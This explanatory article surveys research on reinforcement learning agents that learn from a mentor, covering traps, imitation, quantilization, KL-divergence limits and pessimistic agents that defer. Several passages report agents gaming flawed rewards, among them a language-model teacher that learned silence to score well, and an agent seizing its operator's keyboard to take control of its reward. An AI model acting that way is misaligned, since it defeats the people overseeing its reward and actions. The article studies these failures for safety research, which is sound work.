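# Can a learning agent exceed its mentor's performance while keeping the mentor's safety?

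## What does it mean to exceed a mentor safely, and why is a mentor needed?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. This works well for board games, where a lost game wastes little more than time, but badly for surgery or driving, where one wrong action can do irreparable damage. A common remedy is to give the agent a *mentor*, a person or trusted program that the agent can copy or consult, or that checks the agent's actions. Papers also call the mentor an advisor, teacher, demonstrator or expert, although "expert" can be misleading because a mentor may be careful but mediocre.

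An agent that relies on its mentor can adopt the mentor's caution. But the theorems about such agents mostly guarantee only that they will do about as well as the mentor, and people build learning agents hoping they will do better. Whether an agent can outperform its mentor while staying as cautious depends on what it knows and where that knowledge comes from.

### Reward, value and traps

At each time step the agent observes the *state* of its surroundings, takes an *action* and receives a *reward*, a number that most papers scale between 0 and 1. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in each situation. The environment is the rule that turns each action into the next state and reward, which the agent does not initially know.

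The *value* of a policy is the reward that an agent following it can expect from now on. Over a fixed number of steps T one can simply add the rewards up. Over an endless life the sum may be infinite, so many papers *discount*: a reward s steps ahead counts only γ^s times its size, for some γ a little below 1. Multiplying the sum by 1 − γ brings it back to the scale of a single reward:

V = (1 − γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

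A policy that earns 0.5 at every step then has value 0.5, whatever γ is. With γ = 0.99, rewards more than about 460 steps away together carry 1% of the total weight.

A *trap* is a state from which the agent can never recover the long-run reward it has lost. A *catastrophe* is an error that acting well afterwards cannot repair. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving well later. A short-sighted agent may enter a trap because doing so maximizes its own discounted reward. For example, an action that gives a reward of 1 immediately and 0 ever after has a normalized value of 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.3 the action is worth 0.7, which beats a steady reward of 0.5, but with γ = 0.99 it is worth only 0.01. For this reason,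 *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines safe actions in the limit where γ approaches 1, as those that preserve the best long-run value still available.

These agents also have *no resets*, so each has one continuous life and never returns to a starting state. Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids this case. Some researchers assume that the environment contains no traps. Others divide the agent's life into episodes and either restart the agent after each one or judge each episode from wherever the earlier ones left the agent, so that a fatal mistake counts against only one episode. Kosoy points out that algorithms with good guarantees of this kind, for sufficiently general classes of environments, eventually enter every trap they encounter.

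### Heaven or Hell

A small example, which Plaut and colleagues call the "Heaven or Hell" problem, shows that no learner can reliably do well without resets or the assumption that every error is recoverable. The agent faces two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which from anything it can observe beforehand.

Suppose the high reward is 1, the low reward is 0, and the rewards differ from the second step on. The agent takes the first action with probability p. If that action leads to Heaven, the agent's expected loss over T steps is (1 − p)(T − 1). If it leads to Hell, the expected loss is p(T − 1). The two losses add up to T − 1, so the larger is at least (T − 1)/2. The agent minimizes this worst case by tossing a fair coin, and it still loses half the available reward in expectation. Learning theorists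 normally require the loss to grow more slowly than T, so that the average loss per step approaches zero. No algorithm can achieve that here in both worlds, because the agent learns which world it is in only by making an irreversible choice.

The example dates back to at least 2000. Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) used it to show, against his own hopes for AIXI, that even this agent cannot do well in both worlds. AIXI is an idealized agent that assigns a prior probability to every computable environment and maximizes expected reward.

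The missing information has to come from somewhere other than the trial. Kosoy remarks that this is not much to ask for any task people can already do, since they have the knowledge. Getting that knowledge into the machine is hard because much of it is intuitive and difficult to state formally. A mentor can pass it on without writing it down.

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, replace the mentor with a safe way to do nothing. At each step the agent may abstain, for a reward of 0, or commit to a ready-made policy that works in familiar situations but may do unlimited harm elsewhere. They also assume that reward changes only gradually as situations become less familiar, so the agent can test the policy near familiar situations with limited loss. The approach works only when there are familiar situations nearby, as their impossibility proof shows. Suppose every situation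 that the agent meets in T steps lies at distance T from the familiar one. In one possible world, committing always gives a reward of 1. In another, it gives 1 − LT at that distance, where L is the steepest rate at which reward can fall. A single commitment in the bad world loses LT − 1, and never committing in the good world forgoes T. The agent has no evidence for either world until it commits, so whatever it does, its average loss over the two worlds grows in proportion to T. For fully general environments, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, conclude that an agent cannot guarantee safety on its own and needs some form of external guidance.

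### The danger of becoming optimal

Hutter responded to Heaven or Hell by lowering the standard. The agent can be judged only on the history it has actually produced, so that a wrong first choice counts as one wrong decision, however much reward it forfeits. It seems harsh to blame an agent for a decision that nobody in its position could have got right. An agent would then be "asymptotically optimal" if its proportion of wrong decisions tended to zero.

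Later work states the idea in terms of value. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the value of its policy converges with probability 1 to the best value available *from its current situation*. An agent in a trap easily meets this standard, because nothing better is available there.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove a "Try Everything" lemma in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. The lemma assumes that the agent's value in the true environment never approaches 1, which would mean near-maximal reward forever. They call this assumption No Heaven. Under it, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must carry out every computable plan of finite length infinitely often from every recognizable kind of situation that keeps recurring.

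The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent tries some plan n times and then never again. Consider a second environment, identical to the true one except that the next attempt at the plan leads to Heaven. Because the agent never makes that attempt, it has the same experience and behaves the same way in both environments. In the second, it therefore repeatedly passes up a value of 1 for a lower one. This contradicts the guarantee, which covers every computable environment.

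If a plan has a probability of at least ε of destroying the agent each time it is tried, the agent's chance of surviving n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.01, the chance of surviving five hundred attempts is below 0.7%. Under the more general theorem, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent, so the agent either destroys itself or loses the power to do so. Cohen and colleagues call this loss incapacitation. The term would not suit a chess program, but it seems fair for an advanced agent acting in the real world, which would have to lose many ordinary abilities before it could no longer cause its own destruction. A slightly weaker theorem covers agents that become optimal only on average over time. The No Heaven assumption matters less than one might suspect, because the asymptotically optimal agents known when the paper appeared try everything with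 or without it.

The theorem applies only to agents that must succeed in every computable environment, and an agent may settle for less. AIXI, for example, may stop exploring once the chance of a gain no longer makes up for the reward lost in looking for it, and Cohen and colleagues think this reasonable. But the agent's behavior then depends on the probabilities it starts with. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show that a bad choice of these probabilities can keep an agent following an arbitrary computable policy forever. They give the agent a high prior probability that any departure from the policy leads to reward 0 forever. The agent cannot observe evidence against this hypothesis while it follows the policy. With the weights they choose, the agent values any departure at no more than ε/(1 + ε), while it values the policy at more than ε. For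 example, if ε = 0.1 and the agent expects a steady 0.5 from its policy, it values every alternative at 0.091 or less. It therefore never departs from the policy and never learns that the alternatives were harmless.

So unlimited curiosity is fatal in the long run, and a cautious agent without outside evidence will keep a poor policy as firmly as a good one. A mentor can supply that evidence without being very wise. Cohen and colleagues observe that a mentor may be unable to recognize that a sequence of actions is dangerous, yet never carry it out because it is complicated and strange. Such a mentor can still offer a *precedent*, which is something that has already happened in the agent's experience or that the agent knows the mentor to do. The agent may also make a *query* (also called deferral or delegation), which is a request that the mentor show or take the action.

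### Two kinds of regret

Regret measures how much reward an agent has missed, and the answer depends on whom one compares it with.

*Regret against the mentor* = the mentor's expected total reward − the agent's expected total reward

*Regret against the optimum* = the best achievable expected total reward − the agent's expected total reward

In both comparisons, the agent and the mentor start from the same state and then follow their own paths. Plaut and colleagues insist on separate paths because, if the mentor were evaluated only in the states the agent reached, an agent in Hell would have no regret, since the mentor could do nothing there either. With separate paths, an agent in Hell whose mentor went to Heaven has a regret of T − 1.

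An agent's regret against the optimum equals its regret against the mentor plus the mentor's regret against the optimum. The agent's two regrets are nearly equal if the mentor is excellent, but an agent with zero regret against a mediocre mentor can still fall far short of the optimum. Regret against the mentor is negative when the agent outperforms the mentor.

### Four actions

A small example illustrates the differences. An agent repeatedly faces the same state and has four actions. Actions A, B and C give rewards of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0 respectively and return the agent to that state. Action D gives no reward and leads into a trap, where every later reward is also 0. The mentor chooses A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, and never chooses C or D, so its average reward is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.53. The agent cannot tell C from D in advance, so the example contains a Heaven or Hell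 problem, except that the agent can avoid both C and D by choosing A or B.

| Behaviour over 1,000 steps | Expected total reward | Regret against the mentor | Regret against the optimum | Chance of the trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the mentor | 530 | 0 | 470 | 0% |
| Always A | 500 | 30 | 500 | 0% |
| Always B | 800 | −270 | 200 | 0% |
| Always C, knowing which action it is | 1,000 | −470 | 0 | 0% |
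| Choose between C and D by coin, then repeat the choice | 500 | 30 | 500 | 50% |
| Choose between C and D on a tip that is right 60% of the time, then repeat the choice | 600 | −70 | 400 | 40% |

The agent with the tip beats its mentor by 70 in expectation, but it accepts a 40% chance of ruin that the mentor never takes. Judged only by regret against the mentor, this agent would be a success. Liaw and Plaut note that the literature treats safety either as a constraint alongside the reward or as something an agent needs anyway to earn a high reward. The gambler example shows that the second treatment is not enough when the benchmark is a mediocre mentor, because a large gain in some worlds can offset a catastrophe in others.

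To exceed its mentor safely, an agent must therefore have negative regret against the mentor and a probability of entering a trap no higher than the mentor's. This probability must account for everything the agent did not know when it chose, so an agent that guesses between C and D does not qualify, even if it happens to pick C. Always playing A keeps the mentor's safety but does not exceed its reward. Always playing B meets both conditions, as does playing C if the agent has good grounds for knowing that it is C. This standard is relative to the mentor, so if the mentor sometimes enters traps, an agent that matches its safety has that risk too.

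In this example, the trap's reward of 0 reflects the disaster, but real reward signals may not reflect disasters. An agent can find a way to score highly that its designers would regard as a catastrophe, and no measure of regret would show the problem. Ebtekar and Cohen therefore prove two separate guarantees for their agent. The first compares its reward with that of its best mentor. The second covers events regardless of their reward. With a suitable setting, the reward-maximizing part of the agent never brings about an event that has a simple enough description unless a mentor has already done so.

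A performance guarantee can set a minimum without setting a maximum. For example, a guarantee that an agent will earn at least 0.53 per step also holds if the agent earns 0.8 or 1.0. The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues about Mentee, an agent that leaves exploration to its mentor, sets such a minimum, and Mentee outperformed the mentor in a simulated grid with traps. The no-regret theorem of Plaut and colleagues likewise limits how far the agent can fall behind its mentor but not how far it can get ahead. No one has proved that these agents will exceed their mentors, but the theorems don't rule it out.

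Other limits on performance come from the agent's design. An agent that can only reproduce its mentor's choices will average 0.53 forever, however much it learns about the rewards. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge a subtler limit of this kind. Their agent does not distinguish good novelty from bad, so it cannot take some harmless actions, and it may be unable to bring about a good outcome that none of its mentors could achieve. The designer could remove such a limit only by giving the agent more information or a different rule, not by finding better proofs.

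In the four-action example, the agent needs different information for each of the two available improvements, B and C. The mentor has played B, so the agent has a precedent for it, but it still needs a reason to believe that B yields more reward and that an action that is harmless when taken one time in ten stays harmless when taken every time. The mentor has never played C, so the agent has no precedent for it and cannot distinguish it from D.

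## Why do imitation, quantilization and closeness penalties keep an agent near its mentor?

An agent can try to collect B's extra reward without risking D by staying close to what the mentor does. It may copy the mentor, choose from the better part of the mentor's behaviour, or maximize reward under a penalty for departing from that behaviour. All three methods exclude both C and D because the mentor never plays either.

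### An imitator that asks when unsure

Small errors in copying a mentor can compound. One wrong action may take the agent to a state that the mentor never visits, where the agent has no example to follow and errs again. For tasks that restart every T steps, Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that a copy with an error rate of ε per action in the mentor's states has an error rate of at most T²ε in the states it reaches itself. This bound is weak when T is large. There was no formal guidance for tasks that never restart until *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) described an imitator that keeps learning as it acts.

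The imitator starts with a countable list of models of the mentor and a prior weight for each, and it updates the weights by Bayes' rule whenever it sees the mentor act. At each step it does the following:

1. It selects a top set of models. A model belongs to the set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models that are more probable.
2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives to that action.
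3. It acts with those lowest probabilities. They add up to less than 1 when the models disagree, and with the remaining probability it makes a query and the mentor chooses.

Suppose two models remain in the four-action example. In the correct one, the mentor plays A 90% of the time and B 10%. In the other, the mentor plays A 80% of the time and B 20%. The imitator then plays A with probability 80% and B with probability 10%, and queries with probability 10%. As long as the correct model stays in the top set, the imitator's own probability for any action cannot exceed the mentor's, so it never plays D.

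The correct model stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. With w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, that is 99%. Queries also become rare. If θₜ is the probability of a query at step t and |A| is the number of actions, then

E[θ₀³ + θ₁³ + θ₂³ + …] ≤ |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12)

The imitator may go on asking forever, but the sum can stay finite only if the queries thin out.

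Similar actions do not guarantee similar lives, so Cohen and colleagues also compare everything that happens over the first t steps. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two policies π and β in a single state it is

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/β(a))

The KL divergence of π from β is the average evidence, over actions drawn from π, that they came from π and not from β. It is measured in *nats* when the logarithms are natural, and it is infinite if π ever takes an action that β never takes. If the correct model stays in the top set, and the world responds to an action the same way whoever chose it, the KL divergence of the imitator's first t steps from the mentor's grows no faster than t^(2/3). The total may increase without limit, but the average per step tends to zero.

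It follows that as the mentor's probability of some event over t steps goes to zero, so does the imitator's, although the bound shrinks extremely slowly. With four actions, the values of w and α above and t = 1,000, the bound drops below 1% only when the mentor's own probability is smaller than about one in 10 to the power of 43 million. The bound on queries is similarly loose. With these values, it does not rule out constant querying for roughly the first 10¹⁶ steps. The theorem is most useful for things the mentor never does, because the imitator's probability of doing them is exactly zero while the correct model remains in the set.

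The imitator did much better than its bounds in a simulated travel agency, where it used about half a million models of the mentor to learn to recommend restaurants to three fussy clients. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it made about 487 queries per run, or roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client left. But the models included the correct one. Cohen and colleagues name two main weaknesses of their results: this assumption, which they concede is often unrealistic for a human mentor, and the need to guess w when setting α.

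The imitator stays at the mentor's 0.53 per step because its algorithm doesn't use reward. Swapping the rewards of A and B would not change its behavior.

### Choosing from the mentor's better actions

A *quantilizer* imitates its mentor but favors actions with higher scores. Jessica Taylor proposed it while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's summary, *New paper* (2015), describes it as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. The agent ranks the actions of a base policy β, here the mentor's, by score. It keeps the best ones until their combined probability under β reaches q, then draws from these in proportion to their probabilities under β. With q = 1, it imitates the mentor. As q approaches 0, it always picks the best-scoring action that β ever takes.

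The safety bound takes two lines. The quantilizer divides the probability of each action it keeps by q, except that it may keep only part of the last one, so π(a) ≤ β(a)/q for every action. For any cost c(a) that is never negative, therefore,

Σ π(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ β(a)c(a)

The designer doesn't need to know what the cost is. A quantilizer's expected cost with q = 0.1 is at most ten times the base policy's, whatever people care about but forgot to put in the score. The quantilizer also has the highest expected score of any policy that respects the cap β(a)/q, because any other policy could improve by moving probability to a better action that has not reached its cap.

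Reward is also never negative here, so the same inequality limits gains. If the mentor averages a reward of 0.02 per step, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 can average at most 0.2.

In the four-action example, B makes up the best 10% of the mentor's behaviour. At q = 0.5 the agent plays B with probability 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and A with probability 0.8, and it earns 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.56. At q = 0.1 it always plays B and earns 0.8, and smaller values of q don't change this. The agent never plays C at any q, because the mentor plays C with probability 0 and 0/q is 0.

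Now suppose the mentor plays A in 89.9% of steps and D, by mistake, in 0.1%, and the score wrongly ranks D first. At q = 0.1 the agent plays D in 1% of steps, which is ten times the mentor's rate and the most the bound allows.

| q | Reward per step if the mentor never plays D | Chance of D per step if the mentor slips | Chance of the trap within 1,000 steps | Expected total reward over 1,000 steps |
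|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.53 | 0.1% | 63% | 335 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.2% | 86% | 242 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 1% | over 99.9% | 79 |
| 0.01 | 0.80 | 10% | over 99.9% | 7 |

The last three columns apply to the mentor that slips. Over ten steps, the agent with q = 0.1 would still outperform the mentor, by about 7.6 to 5.3, but would have a 10% chance of falling into the trap, compared with the mentor's 1%. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises this objection in general terms. Lowering q seems to improve performance but increase risk, possibly until the agent suddenly fails, and it is unclear how to choose q or where to get a trustworthy base policy.

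Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, partly answers how to set q. He splits true performance into the score and a hidden part that the score leaves out. If the hidden part is never positive, and the mentor loses at most k to it on average, then the quantilizer's true performance is at least its expected score minus k/q. With the mentor that never plays D, this guarantee is 0.5 + (0.03 − k)/q for any q from 0.1 to 1. The guarantee is therefore best at q = 0.1 if k is below 0.03 per step, and under plain imitation (q = 1) if k is above 0.03. According to the online post *When to use quantilization*, the method is worthwhile when some of the mentor's fairly common actions are substantially better than the average.

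The guarantee fails if actions can have large hidden benefits as well as hidden harms. Suppose that each A has an unscored benefit of 1 and each B an unscored harm of 9. The mentor's average hidden effect is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, so the mentor looks harmless. The quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses only B and does 9 units of hidden harm at every step. Carey proves that only exact imitation has any guarantee in this case.

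His experiments gave mixed results. In three simulated tasks with misleading scores, agents that maximized the score got high scores but did badly at the real task, and quantilizers did better than they did. The comparison with imitation is more relevant to exceeding a mentor, and only one quantilizer clearly beat imitation, using q = 0.01 to control a hopping robot. In the other two tasks, driving a car up a hill and playing video pinball, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, even though pinball was the only task where the theory provided a guarantee.

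Quantilization can also work without a mentor if mistakes are recoverable. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), an agent explores until it has visited every state, then randomly picks a state whose observed reward is above a threshold and stays there. If at most 0.1% of the states have false observed rewards and the threshold is suitable, the agent loses at most about 0.06 reward per step on average. But in a world with traps, the agent would fall into one while trying to visit every state, before it starts to quantilize.

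### Paying for distance

A designer can limit the agent's KL divergence from the base policy instead of capping how much more often the agent may take each action. The limit can be a fixed bound or a penalty subtracted from the reward. Language model developers commonly use this method. They first train a model to predict human text, then train it further with reinforcement learning, using the original model as the base policy.

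A limit on KL divergence is also a limit on improvement. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the gain over the base policy in a single state is

Σ (π(a) − β(a)) r(a) ≤ TV(π, β) ≤ √(KL(π‖β)/2)

TV, the *total variation distance*, is the amount of probability that must move to turn β into π. The gain is largest when all of it moves from actions worth 0 to actions worth 1, which explains the first step. The second step is Pinsker's inequality. With a budget of 0.02 nats, the reward per step can therefore rise by at most 0.1, and with 0.5 nats by at most 0.5. From 2 nats upwards, the formula no longer limits the gain.

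In the four-action example, the policy that plays B 20% of the time has a divergence of 0.044 nats from the mentor. Pinsker's inequality allows a gain of up to 0.15, but the actual gain is 0.03 because A and B differ by only 0.3. Always playing B gives a divergence of log 10, or 2.30 nats, and playing C with any positive probability makes the divergence infinite.

KL divergence is a better choice than total variation, which would let the agent move a little probability to an action that the mentor never takes. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that under a limit on total variation, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize the possibly flawed reward. A chi-squared penalty is even stricter than KL when the agent's probability for an action is many times the mentor's. *When to use quantilization* points out that an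 agent that picks the single action with the best weighted sum of reward and log β(a) may always pick the same one, and the hidden loss from that action can be unlimited. A KL penalty avoids this because it applies to the whole distribution, including its concentration on one action.

A budget of a given size limits the agent's risk far more if it covers the agent's whole life than if it applies to each step. Suppose a mentor plays D by mistake once in a million steps, and so has a 0.1% chance of entering the trap in 1,000 steps. With a budget of 0.082 nats per step, the agent can play D 1% of the time, which makes it almost certain to enter the trap within 1,000 steps. If the 0.082 nats must cover all 1,000 steps together, the agent's chance of entering the trap cannot exceed about 3%.

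A lifetime budget also limits the agent's gains. The lifetime divergence is the expected sum of the divergences at each step. Spreading 10 nats over 1,000 visits to the same state raises total reward by at most 0.3 × √(1,000 × 10/2), or about 21 units, while always playing B would raise it by 270 but use 2,303 nats. The agent can gain more from a small budget when one early choice affects everything after it, but it can also do more harm for the same reason.

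### Closeness to a copy of the mentor

So far the base policy has been the mentor's actual policy, but in practice it is usually a learned copy. Training makes KL(mentor‖copy) small, whereas safety requires KL(agent‖mentor) to be small. Suppose a copy of the four-action mentor gives D a probability of 1% because it has too little data to rule D out. KL(mentor‖copy) is then only 0.01 nats. An agent that behaves exactly like the copy has zero divergence from it, but its divergence from the mentor is infinite because the mentor never takes D, and it enters the trap after about 100 steps on average.

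Cohen and colleagues show that more data hardly helps with this problem if the copy is an ideal Bayesian one. Such a copy gives every computable model of the mentor a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the length of the model's program in bits. Any model has a variant that behaves identically until some event E occurs and maximizes the agent's reward from then on. The variant's program needs Δ more bits to describe E, the reward function and the search for a good policy, so its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's. Until E happens, both models make the same predictions, so no amount of data changes the ratio of their weights.

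When E happens, the copy therefore assigns reward maximization a probability of at least 2^(−Δ). The agent can switch to that behaviour for a one-time penalty of about 0.69Δ nats and keep it for the rest of its life. If Δ were 30, the penalty would be 21 nats, whether the agent lived for another hundred steps or another billion. The mentor's caution makes no difference, because the copy has no data on what the mentor does after E. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, whose developers constantly meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

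The theorem is alarming only if very high reward is a bad sign, for example because the agent can get it by taking control of its own reward signal. The theorem also concerns a predictor that no computer can run. To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher in a written conversation. The teacher's reward was another program's rating of how positive the student's replies sounded. The Mixtral-8x7B base model played the student and served as the base policy. The researchers capped the teacher's total divergence from the base policy at 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation.

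With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and the rating program scored an empty reply as neutral, at 0.5. The teacher used much of its 20 nats on the first few silences. After that, the base model predicted more silence, so staying silent used very little. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it did the same things less consistently. Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared the transcripts and chose the untrained base model over the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time and over the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time.

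A budget of 10 nats roughly corresponds to behaviour that the base policy would show once in 22,000 conversations, but Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly say nothing to a student who had just written "I didn't want to bother you." The agent was probably much further from real people than from the base policy. When they made the conversations longer with the same total budget, silence was about as frequent at 10 nats and more frequent at 20, although the divergence per token had fallen. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can switch to simple behaviour with little divergence from the base policy. It doesn't test whether optimal behaviour is generally simple, because silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its being optimal.

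Their remedy is to use the cautious imitator of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda as the base policy. Its probability for each action is the lowest in the top set, so while the correct model is in the set, that probability is no higher than the mentor's. A lower β(a) makes the ratio π(a)/β(a) larger, and therefore

KL(agent‖cautious copy) ≥ KL(agent‖mentor)

Any agent within budget of the cautious copy is then also within budget of the mentor. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

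The drawback is that the agent must sometimes stop and ask the mentor. In the earlier four-action example, the two models of the mentor left A with 0.8 and B with 0.1. An agent that always chooses for itself there diverges from the cautious copy by at least log(1/0.9), or 0.105 nats, at every step. If its divergence budget is smaller, it has to leave some choices to the mentor. Queries become rarer at the rate given earlier, but only under the assumptions made there. Nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of the cautious copy for a large language model. An ensemble of models might work, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse one where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities.

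### How large can the gains be?

The gains can be large when the mentor occasionally does something excellent and the score reflects it. If a mentor completes a whole task once in 100 attempts, an agent that always reproduces the successful attempts can raise the success rate from 1% to 100%, with a KL divergence from the mentor of log 100, or about 4.6 nats. The quantilizer that always plays B is a milder example.

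Playing a good action consistently over a long life requires a much larger departure from the mentor than playing it once. The mentor in the four-action example plays B at all of 1,000 steps with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that ranks whole lives rather than single actions draws from the best tenth of the mentor's lives, in which B occurs about 117 times instead of 100. It earns about 535 in total, against the mentor's 530. Quantilizing at every step earns 800, but the limit of ten times the mentor's expected harm then applies only to harm that adds up step by step. Harm that depends on a combination of actions can grow by much more than a factor of ten.

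The restriction is worth accepting only if the reward is untrustworthy. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) illustrates this for language models trained on a learned estimate of human preferences. A KL penalty greatly improved the results when the estimate was an ordinary one, but made them worse when the estimate had been deliberately adjusted to avoid overrating responses.

Cohen and colleagues expect their method to allow "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance" and say they have no roadmap to anything better. In an online discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader objects that such a plan works only until someone wants the AI to do what they could not do themselves. Another replies that predicting what deserves reward in a new situation may be no easier than predicting normal behaviour there. The counterargument is that people can recognize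 a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if they would never have taken some of the steps towards it. The mentor could recognize C's reward in the same way, but only after the agent had risked playing D.

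## Can a pessimistic agent that defers when unsure outperform its mentor?

An agent that uses its mentor only to learn how the world works does not have to act like the mentor. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that assigns probabilities to possible environments and possible mentor policies, and updates both by Bayes' rule. At most steps, it takes the action with the highest expected reward. It explores by handing control to the mentor, which it does more often when it expects to learn more from watching.

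Mentee measures learning by the KL divergence of its updated probabilities from its current ones. Its prior has finite entropy, so there is only a finite amount to learn, and the probability that it queries the mentor tends to zero. As this happens, Mentee comes to predict correctly what would happen if the mentor took over, and it would change its behaviour if the mentor's were better. In the limit, its value is therefore at least the mentor's.

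In the grid experiment, each of 100 cells had a 20% chance of holding a trap, which gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than this mentor on average. It also earned more than the three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor in about 6.7% of steps.

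However, only Mentee's exploration is safe. Cohen and colleagues concede that Mentee could generalize badly and destroy itself while trying to earn reward. In the four-action example, suppose Mentee has learned the rewards of A and B and gets a tip about which untried action is C, from a source that is right 85% of the time. Following the tip has an expected reward of 0.85 per step, compared with 0.8 for playing B, so Mentee follows the tip and accepts a 15% chance of the trap.

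### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, change how the agent plans. Their agent starts with a countable list of world-models, each a rule that predicts the next observation and reward from the history and the latest action. At each step it does the following:

1. It updates the weight of every world-model by Bayes' rule.
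2. It takes the most probable models, in order, until their combined weight exceeds β. Here β is a number between 0 and 1, not a base policy.
3. For each policy, it finds the lowest value that any model in this set predicts.
4. It selects the policy for which this lowest value is highest. That value is the agent's *pessimistic value*.

Suppose only two world-models remain in the four-action example. The tip is right in the first (weight 0.85) and wrong in the second (weight 0.15). With β = 0.8, the set contains only the first model, so the agent follows the tip. With β = 0.9, the set contains both models. The worst result of either untried action is then 0, so the agent plays B, whose worst result is 0.8.

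Pessimism alone would discourage the agent from learning anything new, so Cohen and Hutter add a rule for deferring. The agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their current weights, and computes the value X that this mentor would achieve in this world. It defers if

X > Y + Z

where Y is its pessimistic value and Z is a random positive number. With X = 0.9, Y = 0.5 and Z uniform between 0 and 2, the agent defers with probability 20%. It also defers whenever Y = 0, since every policy then has a worst case of no reward at all. If it already earns 0.8 from B and every plausible model of the mentor earns 0.53, it doesn't defer.

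Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the limit, the agent's policy is at least as valuable as the mentor's, and that the probability of the agent querying the mentor tends to zero. They assume that the list includes the true world, that a similar list includes the mentor's true policy, and that the rewards the agent actually receives stay above some positive minimum.

A model that keeps making wrong predictions loses its weight, so the models still in the set eventually predict the results of the agent's own policy correctly. If one of these models predicts more reward from the mentor's policy than from the agent's, the agent keeps deferring with a probability that does not shrink, and it learns how much reward the mentor's next k steps yield. Any predicted gain must then come after those k steps, and discounting shrinks it toward zero as k grows.

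The theorem gives no convergence rate, so the agent may take arbitrarily long to catch up. It also compares the two values from the agent's current history, which means an agent already in the trap would satisfy it, so safety has to be proved separately.

### Respecting precedent

Let E be any event that a program can recognize from the history, including the latest action, within the computing limits that the designer sets for the world-models. Let μ_E be a world identical to the true one until E happens, after which every reward is 0. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of the agent ever being the first to cause E, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

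(1 − β)/w(μ_E)

where w(μ_E) is the prior weight of this imaginary world.

Until E happens, μ_E keeps its weight in a fixed ratio to the true world's, like the variants that made an ideal copy of the mentor unreliable. The true world's weight is unlikely to fall far, because the probability that it ever drops to a fraction x of its starting value is at most x. So if β is close enough to 1, μ_E probably stays in the set until E happens. While it is there, any action that causes E has a worst case of 0, so the agent either finds a better action or defers.

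The designer doesn't have to describe E, or even recognize it at the time. But β may have to be extremely close to 1. If μ_E has a prior weight of one in a million, the bound on the risk is useless at β = 0.99, and lowering it to 1% requires β = 1 − 10⁻⁸. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long initial period under the mentor's control would help, because it can greatly raise the weight of the true world, and of μ_E with it.

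Cohen and Hutter also suggest that pessimism could protect a reward signal from tampering. If an operator types in the agent's rewards, one world-model might equate reward with the number typed and another with the operator's satisfaction. An ordinary Bayesian agent might seize the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent with both models in its set would expect little reward from doing so, because the operator would not be satisfied. They present the argument as informal and ask for more rigour before anyone relies on it.

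### A proven gain over the mentor

Cohen and Hutter prove that their agent does better than its mentor in one simple case. The mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between "heads", which gives a reward of 1, and "tails", which gives 0.5, so its average reward is 0.75. Whatever the value of β, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run.

This is because the agent's value must eventually stay near or above 0.75 at every step. An agent that strictly alternated would average 0.75, but its discounted future reward would be slightly lower just before each tails, so the agent has to choose heads more often than tails. With γ = 0.99, the proof guarantees heads in only about 50.07% of steps, although the agent may well choose heads every time.

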